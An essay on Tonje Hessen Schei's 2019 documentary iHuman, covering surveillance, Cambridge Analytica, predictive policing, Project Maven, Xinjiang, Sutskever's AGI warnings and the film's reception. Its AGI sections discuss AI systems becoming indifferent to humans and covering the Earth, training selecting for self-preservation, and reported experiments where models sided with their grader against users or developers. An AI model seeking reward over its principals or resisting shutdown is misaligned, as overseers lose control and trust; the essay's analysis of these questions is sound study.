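# iHuman (2019): Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary on artificial intelligence, power and surveillance

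## The making of iHuman and its case about surveillance and power

*iHuman* is a 99-minute Norwegian documentary about artificial intelligence (AI). Tonje Hessen Schei wrote and directed it, Jonathan Borge Lie produced it for the Oslo company UpNorth Film, and it premiered at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA) in November 2019. Most of the film is about power: who collects data about people, who owns the software that analyses it, and what companies, police forces and armies do with the results. The film also argues, more speculatively, that machines may soon become more capable than humans and may be indifferent to them.

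Much of the film is now dated. People still quote it largely because of its interviews with Ilya Sutskever, whom Hessen Schei filmed while he was chief scientist of OpenAI, before the company released ChatGPT. The Guardian recut those interviews into a short film in November 2023. Norwegian schools also use the full documentary, and NDLA's *iHuman* page, part of a shared library of teaching materials, provides discussion questions about it.

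### From drones to AI

Hessen Schei has made independent documentaries since 1996. *Play Again* (2010) was about children and screens, and *Drone* (2014) was about the CIA's secret drone war. In Airwars' *An interview with the makers of new drone documentary* (2014), Hessen Schei called drones "just the beginning of this new kind of warfare" and said that people could only guess at what was coming. *iHuman* is partly an attempt to guess. Some of its most detailed material is about the Pentagon's efforts to analyze drone footage with software. Barbara Majsa, reviewing *iHuman* in *Is There Any Hope Left for Us?*, found it very similar to *Drone* in style, tone and message.

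*iHuman* took about five years to make, with work in the US, Europe and China. Hessen Schei told Mitchell (2019), in *Can AI help the film industry?*, that it had involved more than 80 interviews. An early pitch, still up on Good Pitch's *iHUMAN* page, promised a more optimistic film than the one released, with AI improving health care and helping to meet the UN's sustainability goals. It also advertised a "groundbreaking use of AI" in the production. The finished film mentions health care only in a few passing remarks. Hessen Schei told Mitchell that it would have been fabulous to feed all the footage to an AI and see what it cut, but they didn't have the money to try.

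The change of tone was deliberate. In Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* article, Hessen Schei acknowledged AI's promise for curing diseases such as cancer, but said that the challenges "totally outweighed" the benefits so far. Hessen Schei did not want AI built into the structures of society until its main problems were solved. The film also had a political purpose from the start. The *iHUMAN* page of Cinephil, the film's sales agent, lists Danielle Turkov Wilson as "impact producer", whose job was to put the film in front of people who could act on it. Wilson wanted the European Union to take the lead in "human-centred AI". The money came mostly from Norwegian cultural funds, with the broadcasters NRK and ARTE/ZDF also involved.

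*iHuman* is conventional in form. People sit and talk, and their voices continue over aerial shots of cities and mountains. The exception is an animated figure representing AI, made by the visual-effects artist Theodor Groeneboom. The IDFA festival's *iHuman* page describes it as a "self-developing structure" that gains autonomy as the film goes on. Most of the systems that interviewees discuss rank adverts, match faces or map crime, and nobody in the film explains how a crime map would grow into a mind. The figure is handsome, but it makes all these systems look like early stages of one creature.

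### The people on screen

Hessen Schei got remarkable access. Besides Sutskever, the AI researchers include Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland. His laboratories developed LSTM, a kind of neural network that has been used on billions of phones for tasks such as speech recognition. IDFA calls him "the father of AI", though several other people could claim that title. Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Hao Li works on computer graphics, including realistic digital faces. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, studies what can be learned about people from their data and is the film's main interviewee on profiling.

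Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. Early in the film, he says AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Speakers from outside the AI laboratories include the technology journalist Kara Swisher, the human-rights lawyer Philip Alston, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union and the European Commissioner Věra Jourová. The cast list on Video Detective's *iHuman* page also includes Robert Work, formerly a senior official at the US Department of Defense, and a former Google employee.

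In *iHuman (2019)*, Piroddi prints a transcript of the whole film without speakers' names, so it is unclear who says some of its most quotable lines.

### Data, profiles and votes

The film begins its argument about power with the data people leave behind, citing IBM's figures of 500 megabytes per person per day in 2012 and an expected 62 gigabytes by 2025. Kosinski, a researcher, says he used Facebook likes, samples of language, credit-card records and browsing histories, and that with enough of each kind of data he could predict behaviour and "reveal important intimate traits". The film then turns to politics, where a computer can work out which message would suit each voter, a task no politician could do by hand.

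The example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. News clips in the film report that the company secretly harvested data on 50 million Facebook users, and the whistleblower Christopher Wylie describes algorithms that profiled people's personalities to "exploit mental vulnerabilities". Kosinski says in Piroddi's transcript that Cambridge Analytica once described its models as based on his work, and that hundreds of other companies use such methods. The Norwegian paper Ny Tid overstated his part when it called him the man behind the company's algorithms.

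Less than a year after the premiere, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Parliament about what its investigators had found on Cambridge Analytica's computers. The ICO (2020) had seized or received 700 terabytes of material and tried to reconstruct from it what the company had done. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had collected Facebook data through an app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, but it could also collect data about their friends, which took the total to as many as 87 million. The film's figure of 50 million was too low. Kogan modelled personality from quiz results and likes, and his company sold Cambridge Analytica data that eventually covered about 30 million US voters. Cambridge Analytica matched these records to its existing files by name, date of birth and location. The combined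 records gave a voter's name, address, likely party and predicted personality.

The harvesting was real, and if anything larger than the film's figure. It is less clear whether the profiles worked. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica mostly used common methods and free software libraries. Its models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy on everyone else was "likely much lower". The company's staff had doubts about this, and about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 election but could not tell which data went into which campaign, and it did not try to measure whether any votes changed. It concluded that the data Kogan passed on covered US voters and could not have been used in the Brexit referendum. Hessen Schei cuts from Brexit chants to Cambridge Analytica within a few lines, so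 a viewer could easily conclude that it was.

Researchers have since measured whether knowing about a person makes persuasion more effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, most of whom discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. In some versions, the model was given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others, its training also used the person's age, gender, ideology and party. Averaged over all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive.

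The experiments used chats rather than adverts, and the models had no personality profiles built from Facebook likes, so the results don't show exactly what Cambridge Analytica could have achieved. Still, I would expect a conversation to give a persuader more chances to use personal knowledge than an advert does, yet the gain from using it was tiny.

AI persuasion in general is still a concern. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat with an AI, lasting seven minutes on average, could get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something neutral, the chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The effect came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause but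 had not yet acted. All the participants were taking a paid survey, and the researchers suspect that outside one, the hard part is getting people to engage at all.

That suspicion fits another part of the film well. A company that chooses what two billion people see already has their attention. The mathematician Silvija Seres, whom 500 Days of Film identifies as the speaker, warns that "when somebody controls what you read, they also control what you think". That's too strong, but control over what people see seems more worth worrying about than the psychological profile, which the film presents more dramatically.

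### Policing and faces

Profiles matter more once people use them to make decisions. Interviewees mention insurers, employers who screen applications and courts that set bail. Their best-argued case is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. One interviewee explains that police in the US stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The software learns from those records and sends officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make arrests. Those arrests are added to the records, so the next forecast points to the same streets. This can happen even if nobody writes prejudice into the code. Nobody in the film names a city or gives a number, so viewers can't tell from it how large the harm is.

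Kosinski also presents average outlines of gay and straight faces and says that software can tell the two apart much more accurately than people can. He calls this terrible news for gay men and women, and adds that the same algorithms could identify atheists or members of the opposition. He wonders whether faces might also reveal depression or a tendency to commit crimes, and concedes that his warnings "may also give some people new ideas".

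Critics have compared this work to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Kosinski answers that bad arguments for a claim in the past don't make the claim false. That is true, but they don't make it more likely either, and he presents no results on criminality in the film. Jourová raises the danger of misuse, asking what Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, would have done with such a tool.

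### Who owns the algorithms

One interviewee says that "a handful of big technology companies" and a few large governments do almost all AI development. Hessen Schei told Business Doc Europe that the people with power over AI are "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men" with a narrow experience of life. The film portrays Google and Facebook as advertising brokers that use AI to match each person with whoever will pay to reach them.

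The film reports more carefully on the ties between such companies and the state. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital firm, invested early in Palantir, a data-analysis company whose co-founder Peter Thiel advised Trump's transition team. Palantir's software combines data on a person's address, job, relatives, travel and social media so that police, immigration officers or intelligence agencies can find that person. The interviewee who explains this connects it to Trump's promise to deport millions of immigrants.

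The film's most detailed example is Project Maven. The Pentagon could film an entire city from the air, but its analysts had time to process only 15% of the footage. In 2017 Google secretly took on work to teach software to identify targets in drone video. Managers told staff the job was worth $9 million at most. Internal emails obtained by reporters put the expected value at up to $250 million, with a path to contracts worth as much as $10 billion. Some employees resigned and others signed a petition.

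Companies and the state are closer in China. A developer there describes a facial-recognition platform that has 300,000 outside programmers and can estimate age, sex and emotion. Another interviewee describes the social credit system as a credit rating with a political test added, and says people may discover its penalties only when they try to buy a plane ticket or enrol a child in school. The most serious evidence comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. A human-rights researcher describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive-policing program that produces lists of people for political re-education. According to the film, 13 million Turkic Muslims live under this surveillance and, by UN figures, between 200,000 and one million Uyghurs are in camps. In Xinjiang, Hessen Schei can point to every step already happening, from camera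 to algorithm to detention, while in the film's other cases at least one step is usually a forecast.

### The race

The film presents competition as the reason nobody stops developing AI. One interviewee says China plans to catch up with the United States by 2020, pass it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, backed by at least $150 billion. Hessen Schei told Business Doc Europe that in such a race ethical considerations "are not the main priority".

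The film's interviewees fear this most in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. One argues that the hardware is already in place and somebody only has to "flip a switch". Another says the US does not want a machine to decide whom to attack, but expects authoritarian rivals to have fewer scruples. If that's right, each side has a reason to loosen its own rules, even if it would not do so without a rival.

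Schmidhuber concludes that regulation will fail because scientists are too curious to obey it and armies are too afraid of falling behind. The European Union passed an AI Act in 2024, but it exempts purely military systems, which is roughly where he expected regulation to fail. Other interviewees end the film by calling for international governance, but none of them really answers his point about armies.

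### Jobs

An interviewee says driverless cars will probably reduce accidents and will eliminate 10 million jobs in the United States. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were covering more than 4 million miles a week in American cities. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so that is less than one mile in ten thousand, and a fleet of this size cannot have eliminated anything like 10 million jobs. The prediction may still come true, but it has no date, so it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

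The remark about accidents has held up better. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same places. That is the company's own figure, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers warned that the comparison requires a lot of adjustment, partly because human drivers don't report around half of their crashes.

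The film also makes a much larger claim about jobs, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do every one of them better than people. This is true by the film's definition of AGI, a computer system that can do any job or task a human does, but better. One interviewee accuses anyone who expects some work to stay human of "betting against science". But the definition doesn't show that such a machine will exist, and a system that merely matched people at most kinds of work would not meet it.

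### "Spying, brainwashing and killing"

In her best-known remark about AI, Hessen Schei told Business Doc Europe that most of what investors put into the industry "goes into spying, brainwashing and killing". The phrase comes from the film, where an interviewee uses the same three words to describe what AI is "mostly being developed for". The interviewee explains that killing means military AI, spying means government surveillance, and brainwashing means the advertising industry. Hessen Schei changes the claim from one about AI's purposes to one about spending, and leaves out the explanation.

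Neither of them gives a total or a share. The film mentions a few hundred million dollars for Project Maven, possible defence contracts of up to $10 billion, and $150 billion for a Chinese national plan that covers civilian and military AI together, but these sums don't establish either figure. If advertising counts as "brainwashing", the remark was perhaps defensible in 2019, when Google and Facebook were among the biggest investors in AI and earned most of their money from adverts. But the same companies also used AI for translation and speech recognition, which don't clearly fit any of the three words. This reading also makes the remark depend almost entirely on "brainwashing", and few people who hear that word next to "killing" will think of advertising.

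## What Ilya Sutskever says about AGI in the interviews of 2016 to 2019

Ilya Sutskever's subject in *iHuman* is AGI, which he expected people to build and was trying to build himself. He says almost nothing about advertising or police software. The film scatters his remarks among other people's, but taken in order they form one argument. He argues that people will build systems that nobody fully understands and that have goals of their own, and that unless someone sets those goals correctly, the systems will treat people much as people treat animals.

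Piroddi's transcript of the film doesn't mark the speakers, so it takes some care to identify Sutskever's words. The Guardian's short film *Ilya* (2023) uses the same interviews, so any line that occurs in both films is almost certainly his, unless it comes from a news clip. The highway analogy occurs in both, as do his remarks on survival, arms races, solar panels and dictatorships. Two passages occur only in the short, so audiences in 2019 didn't hear them: his account of how a simple rule produces a complex model, and his statement that AGI could come soon enough to take seriously.

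At the end of the film, Sutskever says the future will be good for the AIs regardless, and that "it would be nice if it would be good for humans as well". The next speaker feels no more responsible for AI than Einstein's parents were for Einstein, and calls himself "not a very human-centric person". Business Doc Europe attributes this second remark to Schmidhuber, though in the transcript it is easy to mistake for a colder continuation of Sutskever's.

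### From a simple rule to independent goals

In the short, Sutskever starts by saying that mutation and natural selection are easy to understand, but that understanding them doesn't explain how the human body works. He thinks deep learning is similar. A simple rule repeatedly transfers information from data into a model, until the complexity of the data has become complexity in the model.

The model is a very long list of numbers. The training program runs an example through it, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Engineers write this procedure and choose the examples, but they don't set the final numbers. An interviewee in the 2019 film makes a version of this point when discussing bail decisions, saying "we have no clue really how they work".

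Sutskever next claims that people will "definitely" be able to create completely autonomous beings with their own goals. This doesn't follow from the first step, because a model can be impossible to understand and still have no goals of its own. A program that books flights has a goal only in the sense that its user gave it one. Sutskever offers no argument for the "definitely" in either film, although all his later claims depend on such systems existing.

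He is more careful about timing. In the short, he says that AGI could come pretty soon or take much longer, and that the probability of it coming soon is high enough to take seriously. He gives no number. In the film, he makes a firmer forecast of "dramatically more intelligent systems in 10 or 15 years from now", but the short leaves out the years. Counting from the interviews, that means 2026 to 2034. AI systems in 2026 are already dramatically more capable than those of 2019, so he was right about that, though the forecast is not about AGI as such.

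Sceptics have long answered that it is too early to work on the problem. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared proposing specific safeguards to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". They are openly hostile to such views and sort them by the kind of mistake they think each involves. Their main reply is a good one, though: the safeguards might take longer to develop than the AGI, in which case there is no time to spare. Littman also complained that there was nothing to experiment on, which is no longer a problem.

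Sutskever then says that a great deal will depend on what the first AGIs believe and want, "so it's important to program them correctly". "Program" is an odd word given his own account of how the models are made. If engineers write only the learning rule, they can't specify a desire directly. Elsewhere in the film he says OpenAI is trying to steer the "initial conditions" of such systems, which is closer to what a developer can do.

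### The highway

Sutskever describes the danger of AGI as indifference. He says an AGI won't actively hate humans, but it will be too powerful. He compares this to how humans treat animals. People love animals, but when they want a highway between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". They build it because it is important to them.

He then limits the comparison to the relationship he expects "by default", and to AGIs "which are truly autonomous and operating on their own behalf". He is therefore forecasting what will happen if nobody succeeds in preventing it, and he excludes systems that do what their owners want, however powerful they are.

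The analogy holds only if AGI is much more powerful than people, has goals that don't come from them, and cares too little about them to change its plans. It could still have some concern for them, just as the road builders in Sutskever's example are fond of animals but build the road anyway. This is presumably why he says elsewhere that an AGI must "care deeply for humans".

Sutskever also assumes, without saying so here, that AGIs and people will want the same land. If AGIs had no use for the places where people live, their indifference would do little harm. His remark about solar panels supplies that premise. He thinks it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth. Ordinary panels over the whole planet, oceans included, would produce something like 18,000 terawatts, roughly 900 times as much power as humanity now uses in all forms. Sutskever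 doesn't say what AGIs would do with that much power or why they wouldn't settle for less, and a claim this large needs an argument. A much smaller expansion could still be terrible for people in its way.

Sutskever's comparison also slightly oversimplifies how humans treat animals. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a superintelligent, sentient AI might judge humans. The paper's review of animal ethics finds that the public, professionals and policymakers generally favour reducing the suffering of animals that may be sentient. British law has recognised even lobsters and octopuses as sentient since 2022. These protections are far weaker than those people give each other, and animals have no say in them. When people build a road, they may put a tunnel under it for the animals in its path or destroy the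 animals' only habitat. Sutskever is still right about who makes the decision, but his comparison doesn't establish how badly the weaker side will do.

An obvious objection is that people are designing AI, whereas animals never designed people. This objection is weak if it relies on something like gratitude. Van Belle considers whether an AI might favour humans as its parents, but he has low confidence in the idea because care for parents may be a product of biology and human society. He admits that none of his proposed principles has empirical support. The objection is stronger if it relies on control, because people may be able to choose what an AI cares about. Deer had no such choice about humans, and if they had, there would be fewer roads through forests.

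Sutskever could accept all of that. His "by default" describes what happens if the design fails, and he presents OpenAI's work as an attempt to make it succeed. The objection therefore doesn't refute the analogy, but moves the disagreement to how likely failure is. His first step matters here because people design the learning rule and get whatever goals it produces, so they have much more influence than the deer had but less than the word "design" suggests. Unfortunately, the film left out his explanation of this, and the analogy looks weaker without it.

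Some researchers think the design will usually work. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, put the chance of things going well "by default" at 90%, according to the survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and expected people to learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so people should prepare for the worst. Shah's "default" includes engineers noticing and fixing problems, while Sutskever's seems to be what happens without such corrections, so both could be right. They would still have to settle whether people could detect a dangerous goal while the system was weak enough to correct.

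### Does selection favour survival?

Between the warning about goals and the highway example, Sutskever says that if people don't set the goals correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else", but he doesn't say what would do the selecting.

He may mean competition among finished systems, where those that resist replacement survive. At present, though, companies decide which models to keep, and they retire old ones when something better or cheaper comes along, which favours models that customers like. Systems would be selected for survival itself only if they could copy themselves or block their own removal, so on this reading he assumes much of the autonomy he is trying to explain.

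He may instead mean training, and here researchers can test him. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how any trait of the answers changes in one step of this process. Give each answer a trait score *s*, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the number by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the average trait level *T* is then

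ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The second term covers changes in the score of the same answer, and is zero for traits that anyone can read directly from the text. That leaves the covariance, which is positive when training makes the answers that show the trait more likely. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Flattery rises to 15%, and the covariance equals the increase, 0.05.

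This is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection, so Sutskever's comparison with evolution is more than a loose metaphor. But the equation has no separate term for survival. Among animals, *ω* is roughly the number of surviving descendants, so a trait that keeps its owner alive has a direct advantage. In training, *ω* depends on reward, and a tendency towards self-preservation would spread only if it correlated with high-scoring answers.

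Traits can spread this way without anyone rewarding them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. When hints were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Each question had four options, so a hint that was right half the time was much better than a guess. Following hints therefore earned reward during training, and the models kept doing it when the hints were bad. In a simpler simulation, they also showed that a trait becomes less common when it goes with low reward, and that a trait absent from all the answers can't spread.

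Two works on reinforcement learning bear on whether self-preservation would go with high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward for its own sake. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which tricks that work on one task compete with a general habit of working out what the grader wants. The habit improves with practice on every task, so with enough variety it can win even if it was rare at the start. The essay adds that the same reasoning could apply to seeking power as a means to other ends, but warns that several of its assumptions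 are unrealistic.

Survival could be another such strategy, since a system gets no reward once it is switched off. That would matter only if the training tasks included a threat of shutdown and a way to avoid it. A developer can leave such tasks out, or reward the system for accepting shutdown, and by the same equation training then works against the trait.

Experiments on the nearest question, reward-seeking, have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with their grader, against users or developers, the longer they had trained. The blogger vigji tried the same experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Neither experiment was about survival. Selection in training can produce traits that nobody asked for, but "survival above all else" is much more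 specific than anything these studies have found.

The highway analogy does not depend on this step. People build roads to get to other cities, and an AGI that wanted to prove theorems could cover a field with data centres to do it. It would need to stay switched on to finish the job, but survival would not be its highest goal. Sutskever's conclusion is therefore better supported than the selection argument he gives for it.

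### Races and dictatorships

Sutskever expects competition to make failure more likely, because if several teams race to build AGI first, each will have less time to make sure that its system cares about humans. (Piroddi's transcript has "multiple kings", almost certainly a mishearing of "teams".) He compares AGI development to an avalanche, "a huge unstoppable force", and concludes that several countries should somehow build it together.

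He says "somehow" without specifying which countries he means, who would control the result, or why a government that expected to win the race would agree to share it. It's also not obvious how countries can steer something unstoppable. He may mean that they can't prevent AGI but can still influence what kind arrives, which would fit his remark about initial conditions.

Sutskever's remarks relate to the film's argument about power when he lists the problems he expects AI to create. He says AI will solve employment, disease and poverty, but fake news will become up to a million times worse, cyberattacks will become more extreme and weapons will be fully automated. He adds that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

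He doesn't explain the phrase, but a plausible mechanism is that machines could replace the soldiers, police officers and clerks a dictator depends on, removing the check that comes from their ability to refuse orders or change sides. The film's material on Xinjiang shows software drawing up the lists of people to detain, and a system that also ran the checkpoints and the camps would need far fewer people willing to take part. "Infinitely" is an exaggeration, since a ruler would still die and other states could still attack, but even a regime that eventually fell could be a catastrophe.

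The worry about the highway assumes an AGI that acts on its own behalf, while the worry about a dictator assumes one that obeys. A perfect method for making an AI serve its owner would remove the first danger, but could be exactly what a dictator wants. Sutskever says that the goals of AGIs should "be aligned with our goals", but never says who "we" are. He also asks who will benefit and who will not, but doesn't answer. His proposal for a project shared between countries addresses both dangers, if no single government can take it over.

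### His numbers

Sutskever says the first AGIs will be very large data centres using "10 million homes' worth of energy". He was speaking in the United States, where an average home uses about 1.2 kilowatts of electricity, so he probably meant about 12 gigawatts. Ten million typical British homes would use only about a quarter as much, roughly 3 gigawatts.

Several American data centres of about one gigawatt were due to open in 2026. Meta said in 2025 that its Hyperion site in Louisiana could eventually grow to 5 gigawatts, and Fermi America announced plans for 11 gigawatts at a single campus in Texas. OpenAI planned 10 gigawatts for its Stargate programme, spread over several sites. A 12-gigawatt site would be around ten times the size of those due in 2026, but close to what some companies now propose. In the late 2010s the idea must have sounded absurd. These plans don't show whether the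 first AGI will need that much power, and Sutskever doesn't explain in the interviews how he arrived at the figure.

Another number appears only in the film, where the speaker asks viewers to imagine their smartest friend with 1,000 equally smart friends, all running 1,000 times faster than real time, so that they do three years of thinking each day. That is about right for each friend, since 1,000 days is 2.7 years. Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020) attributes the prediction to Sutskever but describes a machine "a thousand times as smart" as a human. The friends in the film are fast and numerous, but no smarter than the first one. They would get through mathematics very quickly, but a drug trial would still take time because patients' bodies would respond at normal speed.

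Finally, Sutskever says computers for neural networks will become "maybe 100,000 times faster in a small number of years". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase takes a little over seven to a little over eight years, so one starting in 2019 would be complete around 2026 or 2027. The film follows his remark with one about building "huge computers", so he may have meant the whole computer, however many chips it contains. If he did, he was roughly right.

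Much of that growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. The chips improved far more slowly. Nvidia rated its 2017 V100 at 125 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and its 2024 B200 at about 2,250 trillion. That is 18 times faster in seven years, and at that pace a 100,000-fold increase would take about 28 years. Comparing the V100's 16-bit figure with the B200's rating for less precise 4-bit arithmetic shortens the estimate to about 19 years, which is still hard to call a small number of years.

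## Premiere, release and critical reception

*iHuman* premiered on 23 November 2019 at IDFA, where it was one of 329 films and new media works. It got more attention than most because Edward Snowden, the former US National Security Agency contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, had agreed to discuss it. Screen Daily (2019) listed the discussion among the festival's highlights in its report on the opening night.

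Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* (2019) reports that Snowden spoke by Skype after the next day's screening. He said it was hard to watch data scientists in the film talk about the kind of work Cambridge Analytica did "almost with a sense of glee", and he praised Jack Poulson, the former Google employee who appears in it. He also said that each phone in the audience was contacting 100,000 services all day long. That sounds far too high for a single phone, and he gave no source. His better point was that a phone detects nearby devices through Bluetooth, so it can help to locate a stranger on the same bus who never agreed to this.

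Ben Wizner, also on the panel, worried more that people would become "as stupid as computers" than that computers would surpass human intelligence. He expected that software would read job applications and grade exams, and that applicants and students would tailor their writing to it.

Hessen Schei was due to speak at the United Nations' annual Forum on Business and Human Rights on Monday 25 November, according to the forum's *Tonje Hessen Schei* page (2019). The film had premiered two days earlier. Few documentaries reach a UN meeting that quickly, but *iHuman* had an impact producer, which is also uncommon.

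### Festivals, prizes and the British release

Cinephil lists 22 festivals that selected the film, most of them in 2020. Several moved online because of the pandemic. In March, CPH:DOX in Copenhagen streamed another talk by Snowden, this time on AI and surveillance. Filmmaker Magazine's *A System of Turnkey Tyranny…* calls the talk "loosely tied" to the screening of *iHuman*. The talk began with what governments and companies were doing with personal data in response to the virus. Hot Docs in Toronto showed the film in its online edition that spring.

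The film's main prize came from HUMAN, a documentary festival in Oslo. One of its distributors, Cinephil, says the prize was for best Norwegian documentary, while Roco Films, which handles the digital rights, says it was the audience award. The festival's *Competitions and Awards* page describes a jury prize of 50,000 kroner for new Norwegian films and another for international films about human rights. It mentions no audience award, so Cinephil is probably right. Hessen Schei's production company, UpNorth Film, had already won the Norwegian prize with *Golden Dawn Girls* in 2018, the first year the festival gave it, according to the festival's *Competitions and Winners 2018* page.

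*iHuman* was one of ten nominees for the 2020 Norwegian Peace Film Award in Tromsø, alongside *For Sama* and *Jojo Rabbit*, according to the award's page *The Jury & Nominees 2020*. The jury chose *Made in Bangladesh*, by Rubaiyat Hossain. Hessen Schei's *Drone* had won the award some years earlier. She also received a 2020 filmmaker award from Chicken & Egg Films, which was not for *iHuman* alone.

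The film reached Britain in December 2020, when the Guardian reviewed it. Roco Films offers 90-minute and 60-minute cuts as well as the full film that festivals showed, so not everyone has seen the same version.

### What critics liked

Cath Clarke gave the film three stars out of five in the Guardian and called the "range and calibre" of the interviews Hessen Schei's real coup. She also singled out Sutskever's highway analogy and praised the film, a little wryly, for gathering worries about AI into "one apocalyptic package". Take One similarly said that the film connects issues that viewers may have encountered separately.

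Meredith Taylor (2020), in Filmuforia, was warmer and gave the film four stars. Taylor found it well paced and good-looking, and even considered its message positive, because AI has made people reconsider what it means to be human. Barbara Majsa thought newcomers would get enough detail to form their own opinions without feeling overwhelmed. Vincent Schilling of Indian Country Today gave the highest mark, 9.2 out of 10, and said he would never look at a phone or security camera the same way again.

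### Old news, told frighteningly

The most common complaint was that informed viewers would learn little. Cinema Bang thought the film would not surprise anyone with even a rough idea of how Amazon or Netflix uses algorithms. SK on Movies (2020) said that others had already raised all of the film's concerns countless times. The Halifax Bloggers reviewer already knew roughly half of the material and asked whether the film revealed more than a good magazine article would.

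This is a fair description of the material on surveillance, because newspapers had covered both Cambridge Analytica and Project Maven heavily in 2018. It is less fair to the interviews with people who were building AI, since few magazine readers in 2019 had heard Sutskever explain at length what he expected AGI to do. Halifax Bloggers also complained of too much theory and too few real examples. That's true of the passages on AGI, where there were no real examples to film, but hard to reconcile with the long sections on Maven and Xinjiang.

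Camden Ferrell (2020), of Disappointment Media, instead attributed the film's thinness to its taking on far more than it could handle, which made some sections feel superficial. Ferrell would happily have watched more than two hours of it, and still gave it 3.5 out of 5. Ferrell's explanation seems more accurate than the complaint about novelty. The film's argument about predictive policing, for instance, is old but sound, and ten more minutes would have given it room for some evidence.

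Reviewers disagreed about the music. One Room With A View compared the film to horror, with its menacing score and an animated AI that looks like one of the monsters of H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*. Majsa called the music "grandiose but not manipulative", and Halifax Bloggers thought the synthesisers made the frightening information easier to take in. A member of the public, writing on Rotten Tomatoes in 2022, complained of gaps of 30 seconds or more filled only with ominous music. How much a score frightens someone is partly a matter of taste, but long stretches of music without speech give viewers no information, and they took up time in a film that several critics found too thin.

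One Room With A View also objected that *iHuman* has no call to action. Climate documentaries usually show how to undo the damage, and those about the internet suggest unplugging, but this film left the reviewer anxious and with nothing to do. Its closing appeals for international governance are addressed to governments, as was much of the campaign around it, including the visit to the UN forum. That doesn't help ordinary viewers, but it may have been a sensible use of a small budget, since officials can change the law and most viewers can't.

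### Can anyone stop it?

The Norwegian paper Ny Tid raised a more serious objection, that Hessen Schei should have challenged the experts' repeated claim that AI development is impossible to stop. Its reviewer called this claim a "dangerous half-truth". If everyone believes it, nobody will try to stop, and the prediction will come true. The reviewer also suspected that the warnings work as advertising, since developers who say their AI may take over the world are also saying that it is very capable.

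The film contains some evidence against the claim. After staff protested over Project Maven, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, so the protest ended only Google's part in the project. "Half-truth" is about right, because individual companies can stop, but it is hard to get them all to stop together.

In *iHuman Review*, Kempler came away from the film convinced that China would win the AI race and that America would "crash and burn" if it continued on its current path. He regretted that Trump saw no need to use algorithms for the good of the whole country. Hessen Schei had called the race an extremely scary situation, but Kempler concluded that America should move faster.

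### Is the film one-sided?

Cinema Bang thought Hessen Schei had picked most interviewees for their suspicion of AI and the companies that use it. Whistleblowers and human-rights lawyers criticise Google and Facebook, and the film ends with a caption stating that both refused to comment. The reviewer wrote that the caption "only really reinforces the one-sidedness".

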